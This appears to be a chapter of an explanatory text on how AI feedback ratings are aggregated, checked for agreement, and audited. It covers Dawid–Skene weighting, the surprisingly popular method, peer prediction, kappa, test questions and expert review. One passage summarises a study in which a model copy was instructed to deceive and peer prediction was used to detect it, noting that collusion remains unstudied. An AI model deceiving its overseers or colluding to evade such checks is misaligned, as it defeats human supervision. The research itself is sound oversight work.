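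$$P(\text{true label is } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_i \theta_i(y_i \mid k)$$

where $y_i$ is the label that rater *i* gave.

The method can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with two labels, one of which applies to 20% of items. Two mediocre raters choose the rarer label for an item, and a better rater chooses the more common one. The rarer label wins the vote two to one, but the formula gives it a probability of only 11%. The method also gives no weight to a careless rater who clicks "correct" nine times out of ten regardless of the answer.

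Combining ratings works much less well when most raters share a mistake. Suppose four generalists and a pharmacist rate 100 answers about medicines as safe or unsafe. The pharmacist is always right. The generalists are also right, except when a confident tone misleads them.

| | 60 safe answers | 20 plainly unsafe answers | 20 confident, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generalist | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
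| Pharmacist | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The majority vote labels 80 answers safe and 20 unsafe. Judged against those labels, the generalists made no errors, while the pharmacist raised 20 false alarms among the 80 answers labeled safe.

Reweighting penalizes the pharmacist for this. Adding one imaginary rating of each kind for every rater and label keeps every estimated error rate above zero. The pharmacist then appears to mark 21 of 82 safe answers as unsafe, and a generalist only 1 of 82. An "unsafe" rating from a generalist therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by 78, while one from the pharmacist multiplies them by only 3.7. The formula gives odds of about 240,000 to 1 that each of the 20 confident answers is safe.

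The calculation stops because the labels have not changed since the first guess. It estimates that the generalists are 100% accurate and the pharmacist is 80% accurate, but the true figures are 80% for the generalists and 100% for the pharmacist. The company is also far more confident in the wrong labels than it would have been after a four-to-one vote.

The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that raters err independently. If they did, four raters would almost never miss exactly the same 20 of the 40 unsafe answers, and one rater who flags answers too readily would be by far the better explanation.

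Companies and researchers may also use such scores to decide which raters to keep. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a project in which annotators marked whether each sentence of an AI answer was faithful to its source. After a first round, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene model to identify and remove several low-performing annotators, and three annotators then labelled each remaining sample. This is a reasonable way to remove careless raters, and nothing suggests that the researchers lost any good ones. But the score alone can't distinguish a careless rater from one who is right when the others are wrong. In the example above, the company would dismiss the pharmacist, and the remaining raters would agree unanimously on later answers.

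### Where the assumptions fail

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Human raters who share the same guidelines, timer and lack of expertise are unlikely to meet this condition. Language models are also unlikely to meet it, because they have overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) credits Balasubramanian and others with showing that correlated errors can reverse which label such a method should choose.

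Kohli ran the Dawid–Skene method on the nine-model panel. In the main test, it was right on 70.7% of items, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. It made almost no difference on two other datasets and improved accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on the remaining one. Even weighting the models by their accuracy on items with known answers raised the main result only to 72.2%. The votes seem to have contained too little independent information for any weighting to help much.

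The method also has no term for difficulty, so it attributes the pharmacist's disagreements to the pharmacist, when they are mostly due to the 20 confident answers. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a similar problem from a project that marked names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a related model, GLAD, for data of uneven difficulty. GLAD gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. But difficulty in GLAD can only lower a competent rater's accuracy towards 50%. The model can't represent an answer that a competent rater gets wrong 60% of the time, so it would not solve the problem in the pharmacist's case.

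The method also works only if the ratings, on balance, favor the correct answers. Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many annotators always give the wrong answer, the model cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. An honest mistake that most raters share on one slice of the data has the same effect. A few items with known answers would help, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites a 2010 finding that even small amounts of such data substantially improve estimates of rater quality. For the pharmacist, though, those items would have to include some confident, unsafe answers.

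Many ratings of chatbots may have no true label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that people can legitimately prefer different answers, which is not the case when they label whether a photograph shows a cat. A rater who likes short answers in a group that likes long ones has a different taste, but the Dawid–Skene method would record the difference as errors and give that rater less influence.

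Removing raters can change the result even when the aim is only to reduce noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings collected for RLHF and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who had only added random error should have moved the averages much less, so these raters evidently leaned in one direction. That doesn't establish that the remaining raters were right, but it does mean that the choice of which raters to trust affected what was judged harmful.

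### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues designed a method for questions on which most people are wrong but some know the right answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of other people will give it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share of "yes" votes falls short of it. The correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted.

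The argument for the method supposes that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a share of yes votes between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share will be close to 60%, which is below the average prediction. A majority says yes in either case, so counting votes gives the wrong answer when Philadelphia is not the capital.

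Asking people how confident they are does not solve the problem. On the Philadelphia question, people who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions can produce identical votes and confidence levels while having opposite correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

They tested the method on 490 items. Three groups of students and other university volunteers (51, 32 and 33 people) judged statements about the capitals of the 50 US states. Another 39 people, recruited online, answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and art professionals and graduate students priced the 90 artworks. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. It reduced errors by 48% on the state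 capitals but only 14% on the trivia. On 81% of the trivia questions, the average predicted vote was between 40% and 60%, so it rarely differed enough from the actual vote to overturn a majority. In the art study, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

The state capitals questions suited the surprisingly popular method because each statement named the state's most populous city, and some people are sure to know that this city isn't always the capital. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that researchers have usually applied the method to factual judgements of this kind.

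In the panel of five, the method can select the pharmacist's correct rating over the majority's. The four generalists each predict that 95% of raters will mark a confident answer safe. The pharmacist, who knows how such answers read to other people, predicts 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% of the panel marks the answer safe, so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular and wins. However, this depends on what the pharmacist thinks the other raters know. If she assumes that everybody knows about the drug interaction and predicts that only 10% will mark the answer safe, the average prediction falls to 78%. "Safe" is then the surprisingly popular answer, and the method selects the majority's incorrect rating.

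A correct majority can be overruled in the same way. If 80% of raters correctly mark an answer safe but the average prediction was 90%, the method selects "unsafe". Ideal raters would not make such a prediction, but real ones may well overestimate how many people agree with them. The panels in the experiments had between 12 and 51 members, which limits the effect of one person's odd prediction on the average. A company that collects three or five ratings per answer has much less protection against such predictions.

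The extra question takes little time. People in the trivia study took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence level and a prediction. The method also needs somebody on the panel to have the right evidence, which is harder to ensure. Prelec and colleagues say that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the best-supported answer may still be wrong. In the CUDA example, every rater saw the same log, which showed no sign of the problem, so the method had no informed minority to find.

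Recent work has applied the surprisingly popular rule to panels of language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how those answers correlate across many questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. They proved that, on average, the correct answer's lead is at least as large under majority vote as under this version of the rule. Their explanation is that language models are capable enough to have weaker shared biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule little to correct.

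That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kohli's panel, in which all nine models were wrong together far more often than they would be by chance. The main proof assumes that the models err independently, although Ai and colleagues extend it to a more general case. A simpler reason to expect the rule to fail here is that predictions estimated from past answers don't include the knowledge that most people are wrong, which the minority had on the Philadelphia question. Ai and colleagues also designed an inverted version of the rule, which they report beat majority vote in all their tests, including one on UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train models on preferences.

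### Paying raters for honest answers

A rater paid a flat fee has little reason to examine an answer carefully. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would help a little, but it would also reward everyone for choosing the most common rating. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules intended to avoid this. These rules score each rater by how much her rating helps to predict another rater's, so she earns more for an unusual judgement that a peer confirms than for an obvious one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests such rules for RLHF, where there is often no correct rating to compare with.

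A common form of the score is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{peer's rating} \mid \text{your rating})}{P(\text{peer's rating})}$$

Suppose that raters mark one answer in ten as wrong, and that when one rater does so, a second does too 60% of the time. If both mark an answer as wrong, each scores log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. Each scores 0.06 if both mark it as right, and −0.81 if they differ. When paired with an honest rater, someone who marks every answer as right without reading it averages −0.03 per answer, while another honest rater averages 0.09.

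Peer prediction therefore gives careless raters a reason to pay attention, but it also gives the pharmacist a reason to lie. Suppose she knows that a confident answer is wrong and thinks her peer has a 10% chance of noticing. She can expect to lose 0.55 if she marks the answer wrong, but only 0.03 if she marks it correct. Honesty is the better choice for her only if she thinks the chance that her peer will object is above about one in four. The usual proof that honesty is the best policy assumes that all raters hold the same beliefs about how one person's judgement relates to another's. But the pharmacist knows something about this answer that her peers don't, and the payment rule can't reward her for it.

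The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, is better for the pharmacist. Raters make the same predictions as in the surprisingly popular method, and their score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of votes to its predicted share. With the predictions in the first version of the example, "unsafe" got 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the pharmacist gains 0.92 points. "Safe" got 80% against a predicted 92%, so each generalist loses 0.14. Raters also get a separate score for accurate predictions, which discourages them from predicting falsely to help their own answer. Like the surprisingly popular method, the truth serum can reward the pharmacist only if she expects to be outvoted.

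Even honest raters may not aim for the highest average score. A cautious person might prefer a small, certain payment to a larger, riskier one, and a company might pay a bonus only above some threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a stronger guarantee, that telling the truth gives a better chance of reaching any given score. They find that no existing peer prediction rule naturally provides this guarantee without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does when raters choose between two options, as in a preference comparison.

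*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on AI models in place of human raters. For each question, a small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, before and after seeing another model's answer. The second model earns a high score if its answer greatly raises that probability. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but those making the mistakes can't as easily guess the correct answer.

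In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs, which recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the answer key. The scores came from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters, yet training on them worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge about fifty times its size. In a separate evaluation, LLM judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

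These results are encouraging for cases where one model deceives and the others don't. The training experiment used four copies of the same model, one instructed to deceive, so the dishonest answer usually differed from the others. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and that collusion needs more research. Even without colluding, raters who share an honest mistake give answers that predict one another just as well as colluding raters' answers do.

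## Measuring agreement and settling disagreement

Payment rules that reward honest ratings are rare and complicated. An agreement statistic is much simpler, and a company can calculate one from ratings it already has if at least two people rated some of the same answers.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that two raters label the same way. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two people who each mark 90% of answers as correct without reading them will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1).

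Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level. The two people who read nothing would score about 0. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement. In its quadratic form, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

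Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For simple labels, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. For scores, it is common to square the gap. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, lists alpha's practical advantages: it works with any number of raters, with scales as well as labels, and when some ratings are missing.

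Fang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An expert and a language model each scored ten conversations from 0 to 2 for how specific a student's study goal was. They gave the same score three times, and the model scored one point higher the other seven times. The average squared gap is therefore 0.7. Between two scores drawn at random from all twenty, it would be 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.22. The disagreements led the researchers to a flaw in the instructions, which had not defined "specific" tightly enough, so the model was also rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable. After several rounds of rewriting, alpha rose to 0.894. (They warn that repeatedly adjusting instructions on the same examples makes the final figure look too good.)

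The model's error was systematic, since it raised every disputed score. The agreement statistic detected it only because the expert did not make the same error.

### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are false, and two raters flag the same 10 of them and pass everything else. They agree on all 100 answers, so $P_o$ is 1. Each flags 10% of the answers, so $P_e$ is 0.82, and kappa is (1 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 1. Alpha is also 1, even though both raters missed 20 of the 30 false answers.

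A more careful pair of raters can easily have a lower kappa. In the table, neither pair flags any true answers.

| | First pair | More careful pair |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged by each rater | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| False answers flagged by both | 10 | 20 |
| False answers flagged by neither | 20 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 100% | 92% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.78 |

A company that chose between these pairs by kappa would keep the pair that missed ten times as many false answers. Kappa and alpha measure only how consistent the raters are with one another, because their formulas don't include the correct label.

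### Rare errors

Kappa can also make good raters look no better than chance. Suppose two raters review the same 100 answers and each flags 2, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the answers, but they would agree on 96.08% by chance (0.98² plus 0.02²), so kappa is −0.02. Alpha is −0.015.

If the four flagged answers are false and the other 96 are true, each rater judged 98 answers correctly, and together they caught every error. The first pair in the table had a kappa of 1 but judged only 80 answers correctly.

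With so few flags, a single answer can also change kappa substantially. If the raters had flagged one answer in common, kappa would have been 0.49. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports real cases of low alpha with rare labels. The researchers had three people label 100 texts for each of a set of published social science studies. In four of those studies, the label of interest applied to fewer than 14% of texts, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement was above 85%. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may have contributed to the low alphas.

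Gwet's AC1, the statistic that Hosking and colleagues used for crowd workers, estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is rare. It is 0.96 for the two raters whose kappa is −0.02, but it would be 1 for the pair that missed 20 false answers. The same ratings can therefore be reported as 96% (raw agreement), 0.96 (AC1) or −0.02 (kappa), so readers need to know which statistic was used and how many errors the raters flagged.

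### Agreement figures for AI feedback

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labellers who produced training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group of labellers, who had not produced any of the training data, agreed on 77.3%.

More recent figures are not much higher, even for specialists with plenty of time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. They averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which tests a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that human agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed.

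Physicians rated model answers for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by marking whether each answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the InstructGPT labellers, but less of their agreement was beyond chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. By a rough calculation, their kappa was a little under 0.4. Chance agreement is about 50% when raters pick one of two answers, which puts the InstructGPT labellers' kappa at about 0.45.

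Agreement also depends on what the raters judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support that models gave to users. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the user's situation, but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. The experts therefore agreed least on endorsement, which is the most relevant of the three to detecting sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval for the endorsement kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to fairly good.

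*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement in NVIDIA's public preference data, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 across more than 40,000 comparisons rated by over 6,400 people. The researchers credit strict recruitment, the removal of weak raters and the filtering of ratings afterwards. The filtering makes the figure hard to compare with the others. Three to five people rated each comparison. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, then discarded the comparison if even those three were more than two points apart. The 0.890 therefore describes only the ratings they kept, and agreement among all the original ratings must have been lower.

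An earlier dataset from the same series shows how far agreement can rise along the way. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, published weighted kappas from three stages of the project:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| After dropping split samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

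The changes to the process included additional raters, at least two human reviews of every rating, the removal of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and clearer guidelines, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. By the end, NVIDIA and its contractor had excluded about half of all ratings. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better rating and how much came from discarding ratings that disagreed.

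*Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2, based on the gap between two answers' scores rather than the scores themselves. It describes 12,000 pairs, while the finished dataset has 10,681, so it probably included samples that the final filter removed. In a second dataset, with four raters per pair, kappa was 0.268. The raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of those pairs, even without counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight.

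### A further rater

Companies and researchers settle disagreements between raters in several ways. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers report their use of human raters, sorts these methods into categories that include majority vote, a tie-breaking third rater, an expert's ruling and discussion until consensus. Some projects keep all the ratings instead of choosing a single label.

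A company can save money by sending a third rater only the answers on which the first two disagree. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Two raters will disagree on 42% of answers, so the company needs an average of 2.42 ratings per answer instead of three. The labels are right 78.4% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

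The saving comes from not rechecking answers on which the first two raters agree, but both raters are wrong on 9% of all answers. On deceptive answers, where each rater is right only 40% of the time, both are wrong on 36%. In the earlier example, the two raters had a kappa of 1, meaning they always agreed, so no third rater would be called and all 20 missed errors would remain.

### Consensus meetings

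GlobalLogic has had raters meet to agree on a single answer when theirs differ. The Guardian investigation that the sociologist Casilli reprinted quotes a rater who said that, in practice, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli comments there that such collaboration can improve accuracy but that status can sway the result.

If a pharmacist and a former teacher disagree in the warfarin case, the pharmacist can explain the bleeding risk and point to a reference, and the teacher will probably change her rating for a good reason. But if the teacher is senior, talks more and wants to get through the queue, the pharmacist may give way. In either case, the company receives two matching ratings. The raters' agreement is no evidence that their ratings are right, because the meeting was meant to make them agree.

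A company could learn more by also storing the ratings from before the meeting. It could then see whose ratings tend to change, and have an expert check whether the changes were improvements. Fang and colleagues give similar advice for research data: when it is uncertain which label is correct, keep both the original and the revised version, with a note of the reason for each change. Records of this kind could establish how often bullying happens at GlobalLogic, which one rater's account can't.

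### Removing ratings and raters that deviate

Keeping only the closest ratings can produce agreement even when raters answer at random. If five people label an answer safe or unsafe by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so the three closest ratings will agree perfectly. HelpSteer2's procedure was much less extreme. It used a five-point scale and added two more raters only if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The average of 3.41 raters per sample implies that this happened about a fifth of the time.

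Still, the rule could remove a correct rating. Suppose two generalists give the confident warfarin answer 4 and 3 on HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4, and a pharmacist gives it 0, for an average of 2.3. Because the gap is large, two more generalists rate the answer, and both give it 4. The three closest ratings are now 4, 4 and 4. The initial disagreement had correctly marked the answer as doubtful, but the answer ends up with a perfect score that doesn't reflect the pharmacist's objection.

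If the pharmacist keeps disagreeing in this way, the company may remove her as well as discarding her ratings, as it would if it relied on the accuracy scores from the Dawid–Skene method. Removing raters with low kappa can even favour those who do no work. If a third rater joined the two who each flagged a different pair of false answers, and passed all 100 answers without reading them, the third rater's kappa with each of the others would be 0, while theirs with each other is −0.02. The third rater would therefore have the highest average kappa.

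In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters separate spammers from people who simply disagree. They used two sets of ratings in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives. They ranked everyone separately by average kappa with the others and by each of two other, more elaborate scores, then removed people from the bottom of each ranking.

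On the harmful language ratings, the filter based on kappa sorted raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only when it removed fewer than 10% of them. It was most accurate when it removed 2% to 4%, or at most five people from a pool with 19 spammers. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters, because it often removed people with minority opinions.

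Most spammers gave ratings that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a person who always picks the most common answer will agree with others fairly often. Filters that look for erratic raters will therefore miss many of the lazy ones.

The study used only two datasets, both about opinions, so its results can't be used to judge whether the dissenters were right. But it establishes that low agreement is poor evidence of carelessness on such questions. Test questions and the time raters spend on each task give a company better evidence.

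Removing unusual raters can also have almost no effect. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed seven outlying physicians' votes from HealthBench, the rate of disagreement changed by 0.06 percentage points. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their ratings. Most disagreement arose from how particular physicians judged particular cases, so excluding the strictest or most lenient physicians would not have removed it.

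### Disagreement as noise or information

Checking agreement is still useful despite these problems. A rater who clicks at random has a kappa near 0 with everyone, and will stand out on a clear task where other people reach 0.7. Low agreement across a whole project often means the instructions are unclear, as they were in the study-goal example, and a company can fix them before it pays for thousands more ratings.

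Some evidence also suggests that using several raters per answer and filtering their ratings improves reward models. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for one built on the same base model but trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had a single rater per answer. But HelpSteer2 also had stronger answers to rate and a different rating procedure, so the filtering may explain only part of the difference.

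*The Consensus Trap* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that high agreement scores require removing dissenting raters or labels, and that people then mistake manufactured consensus for quality. A majority vote can silence minority views on toxicity or safety, where people with different experiences may reasonably reach different judgements. The criticism applies to a kappa calculated after removing half the ratings, but it is too strong as a general claim, because people can also agree when a task is clear. For example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had agreement above 0.85 in a pilot for the study-goal project, before the project used the language model.

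Some disagreement is noise, in that the same person would answer differently on another day. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, then repeated the task between five weeks and ten months later. The expert's kappa with their own earlier labels was between 0.17 and 0.29, even though they had designed the labels. This was one person doing an unusually interpretive task, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 22.5% is due to such inconsistency. Showing raters a few answers twice would be an easy way to find out.

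Other disagreement can give a company useful information. A separate group of physicians had classified some of HealthBench's prompts by type of uncertainty. Raters split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was unclear, but on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked necessary context. Doctors evidently disagreed more when they had to guess what the patient meant. A company could examine the disputed cases and supply the missing context, but removing the dissenters would hide the problem. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so the cause of most of it is still unknown.

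Whether a company should preserve a disagreement or resolve it depends on the question. A split over the length of a reply reflects differences in what people want, and averaging the ratings hides those differences. But if four out of five raters say that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, somebody should look up the answer rather than treat the split as a probability. Written reasons, which both GDPval and HelpSteer3 collect, help to tell the cases apart. "Too long" is a preference, while "raises the risk of bleeding" is a claim that a pharmacist can quickly check. This works only if at least one rater objects, and nobody objected to the 20 false answers that the pair with perfect agreement let through.

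## Test questions, audits and expert review

A company needs knowledge from outside its group of raters to find false answers that all of them have approved. It can insert test questions into the raters' work, have an expert review a sample of their ratings, or pay experts to do the rating. Any of these can catch a shared error if someone who knows better looks at the answers where it occurs.

### Test questions

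If a rater gets a share $p$ of questions wrong, the probability that she fails at least one of $n$ test questions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a rater who is wrong 10% of the time, 20 test questions give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But a company that removed everyone who failed a single question would also lose many good raters, as a comparison with someone who is wrong only 2% of the time makes clear:

| Reason for removal | Rater wrong 2% of the time | Rater wrong 10% of the time |
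|---|---|---|
| Fails at least 1 of 20 | 33% | 88% |
| Fails at least 2 of 20 | 6% | 61% |
| Fails at least 6 of 100 | 2% | 94% |

A test of 100 questions distinguishes the two raters well, but only if it resembles the rest of the work. Suppose drug interactions make up 1% of the work, and a rater gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A test of 20 randomly selected questions has only an 18% chance of including a drug interaction, so she will usually get full marks. With 100 questions, the chance rises to 63%. If the test writer left out drug interactions, the rater will pass however long the test is, and so will every other rater who makes the same mistake.

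The usual advice on choosing test questions makes such gaps more likely. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions that look like ordinary tasks and have highly certain answers. A wrong answer can't help judge a rater if careful people would split evenly on the question. To find certain answers cheaply, they use a reward model and pick the comparisons where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human choice in more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth.

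Liu and colleagues conclude that the model reliably recovers the true preferences. But the match would be just as good if the model had learned a mistake that most human raters make. A comparison in which nearly everyone prefers a confident but wrong answer could then become a test question that treats the wrong answer as correct. They also suggest having experts filter the selected questions, which should prevent this if the experts look up the facts.

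One experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, compared hidden test questions with plain instructions like "Please select the first option". People who got all the test questions right were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who missed any, and this gap was larger than the corresponding gap for the instructions. The instructions are easy to recognise, and a rater can follow them without judging anything.

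Both kinds of question mainly measure effort. In one version of the model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater judges an item carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks at random:

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \theta p^* + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that a fully committed rater would pick A. If careful raters tend to make the same mistake, $p^*$ already includes it, and a rater who makes it can still have a perfect $\theta$ of 1.

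Longer tests also help less than the table suggests if passing earns a bonus. Raters who know about the bonus can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark, where luck matters most. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if raters' effort were fixed. At that rate, going from 20 questions to 80 divides the variance by about 2.4.

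Test questions are a good way to check claims of expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who had identified themselves as experts in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. A local group of students with relevant training scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. The crowd workers may not have realised that the recruitment site's category meant linguistics, but a company that recruited by that category alone would not have got the expertise it paid for.

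### Random audits

An auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which errors to test for. If an error affects 1% of answers and an expert checks 300 at random, there is a 95% chance that the error appears at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For an error that affects a fraction *p* of answers, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks, so an error in one answer per thousand needs about 3,000.

An auditor who finds one case of an error in 300 answers can't tell much about how common it is, because that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. She also can't tell whether one rater slipped or most raters would have made the same mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error three times, which might suggest a pattern, she would have to check about 630 answers. It would take less work to give the one bad answer to ten other raters and see how many of them pass it.

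A reviewer who already suspects that an error occurs in a particular type of answer needs far fewer checks to find it. Suppose that 5% of all answers concern drug interactions and a fifth of those contain the error, so it appears in 1% of answers overall. Checking 14 answers about drug interactions then gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one error as checking 300 random answers.

These figures assume that the expert recognises every error she sees. If she misses half of them, the chance of finding the 1% error in 300 checks falls to 78%, and she needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. The value of an audit therefore depends on whether experts catch errors that ordinary raters miss, and on how many errors the experts miss.

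### What experts see that crowds miss

The best-known comparison comes from machine translation, though the systems in it are long out of date. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-judge translations of news articles that WMT, an annual competition, had ranked in 2020. Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. WMT had used crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. Its organisers had removed ratings from people they considered untrustworthy.

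The professionals used a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). They highlighted each error, up to five per segment, and gave it a category and a severity. A formula then turned the marks into a score, with 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Freitag and colleagues also had another group of professionals and a group of crowd workers rate the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. This makes it possible to compare different people using the same method. Three of the translations changed places as follows:

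| Translation | WMT | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, into German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| A human translation into English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (a machine), into English | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above the output of every machine translation system. For Chinese to English, the WMT ranking was negatively correlated with the MQM ranking, so systems that ranked higher in WMT tended to rank lower under MQM.

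The paraphrase in the first row was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, the raters systematically misjudged one kind of translation, and WMT's quality controls would not have removed the error because the raters were not careless.

Expertise may not explain the whole difference. WMT's crowd workers compared the English translations with a human reference instead of the Chinese original. Their average scores for the ten English translations all fell between 4.83 and 5.11 on a 0–6 scale, so chance could easily have changed the order. Each segment also had one crowd rating but three professional ones. Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard, but translation quality has no answer key, and professional translators may simply prefer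 the way other professionals translate.

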